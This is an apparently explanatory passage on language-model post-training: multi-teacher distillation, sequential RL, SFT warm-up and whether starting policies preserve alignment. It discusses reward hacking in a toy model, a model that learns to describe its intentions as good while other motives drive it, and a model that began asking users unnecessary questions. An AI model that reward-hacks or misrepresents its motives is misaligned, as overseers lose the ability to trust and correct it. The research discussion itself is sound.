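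Distillation is harder when two rewards apply to the same answer, because no domain label can separate them. Suppose one teacher was trained for accuracy and another for brevity, and each supervises half of the student's answers to a prompt. If we treat the whole answer as one choice, the student that minimises the average of KL(student‖teacher) gives each answer a probability proportional to the square root of the product of the teachers' probabilities.

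| Answer | Accuracy teacher | Brevity teacher | Student under MOPD | Student copying both teachers' samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Short, wrong | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Short, correct | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

MOPD favours the answer to which both teachers give reasonable probability, but the student still gives the short wrong answer 27 percent of the time. If neither teacher ever gave the short correct answer, the student would not learn it from them. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct addresses the conflict between brevity and correctness more directly.

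A conflict between objectives can also reappear as behavior that varies with the type of prompt. Beam's developers tested for this by putting hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher.

Interference can also happen within a single teacher. Beam's alignment teacher trained on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information, and then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced this by adding penalties to the helpfulness reward, so they still had to balance rewards even with separate teachers.

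### Training objectives in sequence

Training on one objective at a time prevents an easy objective from dominating a shared update, but each stage can undo the one before. Suppose both contexts in the bandit start with a success rate of 0.1. Training on context 1 alone until J_1 reaches 0.99 lowers J_2 to about 0.004, because the shared bias moves towards action 1. Training on context 2 then takes about 140 time units to raise J_2 to 0.5, compared with 13 when training on both contexts together. By the time J_2 reaches 0.99, J_1 has dropped to 0.38.

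After a second round of training on each context, J_1 is 0.97 and J_2 is 0.99, because the policy gradually shifts what it has learned onto the parameters that the contexts don't share. Schaul and colleagues speculate that something similar happens when joint training learns tasks one after another, because competition between the tasks makes the policy keep practicing the old ones.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes the same problem in language models as a "see-saw effect", in which sequential fine-tuning improves one domain and degrades another. A developer can reduce the risk by continuing to train on some earlier tasks or by using an earlier checkpoint as an extra teacher. Liang and colleagues used a frozen copy of their merged starting model as the extra teacher for about a sixth of the new prompts.

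A behaviour can survive later training that never tests it, as the maze agents' preference for their first goal did. But *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that a convention learned in SFT can disappear quickly if no reward in RL covers it, even while reasoning scores improve. It is safest to assume that every behaviour worth keeping needs a test at every stage.

### Warming up the starting policy

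Supervised warm-up makes a desired behaviour common enough for RL to reinforce. Beam's developers wanted the model to decline factual questions it could not answer, which it rarely did at first. They fine-tuned it on a set with about two abstentions for every correct answer. They then ran RL on questions where the model's sampled answers earned different rewards, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Confident errors became less common during RL, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same.

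Warm-up can help even when it brings no immediate gain. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained an agent to shorten its own context by writing notes. Fine-tuning before RL hardly changed accuracy, but the agent then used the note-taking tool more than four times as often. After RL, this agent was 8.8 points more accurate than one trained with RL alone, which had learned to avoid the tool.

The score after warm-up is therefore a poor predictor of how useful the checkpoint will be. When Beam's developers rewrote their demonstrations to make the reasoning more concise, the model's initial conversation score stayed the same but rose much faster during RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* compared hundreds of models and found that some with better SFT scores performed substantially worse after RL than models without SFT. Whether a model succeeded at least once in many attempts was a better predictor, as we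 would expect if RL depends on finding rare good answers. Too much warm-up can also hurt. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* attributes poor later results to models drifting too far from their original distribution.

### How long a warm-up lasts

Geodesic Research wants to use the checkpoint before RL to protect alignment. It argues that long RL on difficult tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, and that misaligned habits may be hard to remove once learned. It therefore wants a starting policy that rarely tries misaligned reasoning, resists learning it, and does not generalize it to new situations. Geodesic plans to test this by preparing large open-weight models in different ways and then training them with agentic RL.

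*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a reason why such preparation might last. Different motives often earn the same reward, so a developer can try to influence the motive without blocking the reward. RL is then less likely to undo the change than if the developer had ruled out a rewarded action. One proposed technique is to prompt the model during training so that it sees an exploit as permitted, not as a betrayal of its user. The post concedes that this might still fail, for example if RL teaches a model to describe its intentions as good while other motives drive its behaviour.

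The argument is weaker when a bad behaviour earns more reward than the good one. In the toy model from Geodesic, faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average and hacks earn 1, so exact gradients eventually lead to hacking from any starting policy that gives hacks some probability. A good starting policy only delays this, by an amount that depends on the update rule. If a policy that almost always makes faithful attempts starts with 1 percent hacks, hacks take about 270 time units to reach 50 percent under the plain gradient. Starting with 0.1 percent extends this to about 2,500. Under an exponential tilt, the same reduction extends the delay only from 23 to 35.

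RL can also remove a behaviour that warm-up made common. *PRIOR* (2026) fine-tuned a model on demonstrations with many tool calls, after which its accuracy was 20 points lower with tools than without them. RL that rewarded only the outcome then cut its tool use from 51 to 5 percent of problems. Tools did not hurt the accuracy of another model, which had learned from demonstrations with few tool calls, and after the same RL it still used them on 75 percent of problems.

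The evidence on alignment itself is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining made models choose aligned actions more often, and part of the benefit survived SFT and preference training. But that later training did not include RL on difficult tasks, which OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) added. It trained one model on stories about aligned AI, another on stories about misaligned AI and a third on neither, then gave all three the same reasoning training.

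The models still differed in the expected order on questions similar to the stories. In more realistic conversations the two story-trained models mostly behaved alike, and on agentic tasks all three had similar average scores. These results are stronger evidence that the stories had a narrow effect than that reward undid the effect, because the RL covered mathematics, coding and reasoning questions and was not designed to reward misaligned behaviour.

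A comment on *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* poses a more direct challenge. In it, a researcher who works with most of the *Alignment Pretraining* team reports that the method did not protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky advice. That fine-tuning was supervised, but the result shows that a good starting policy can fail when later data trains the model against it.

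These results fit the formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, in which a behaviour spreads or dies out depending on its advantage under the reward. Beam's developers estimate that advantage from a few dozen scored groups before RL begins, so they can change the reward if it would undo the warm-up. They used these predictions to reduce unnecessary formatting and heavy use of templates. The same check would be harder for motives, because a developer would first have to recognise the motive behind each output.
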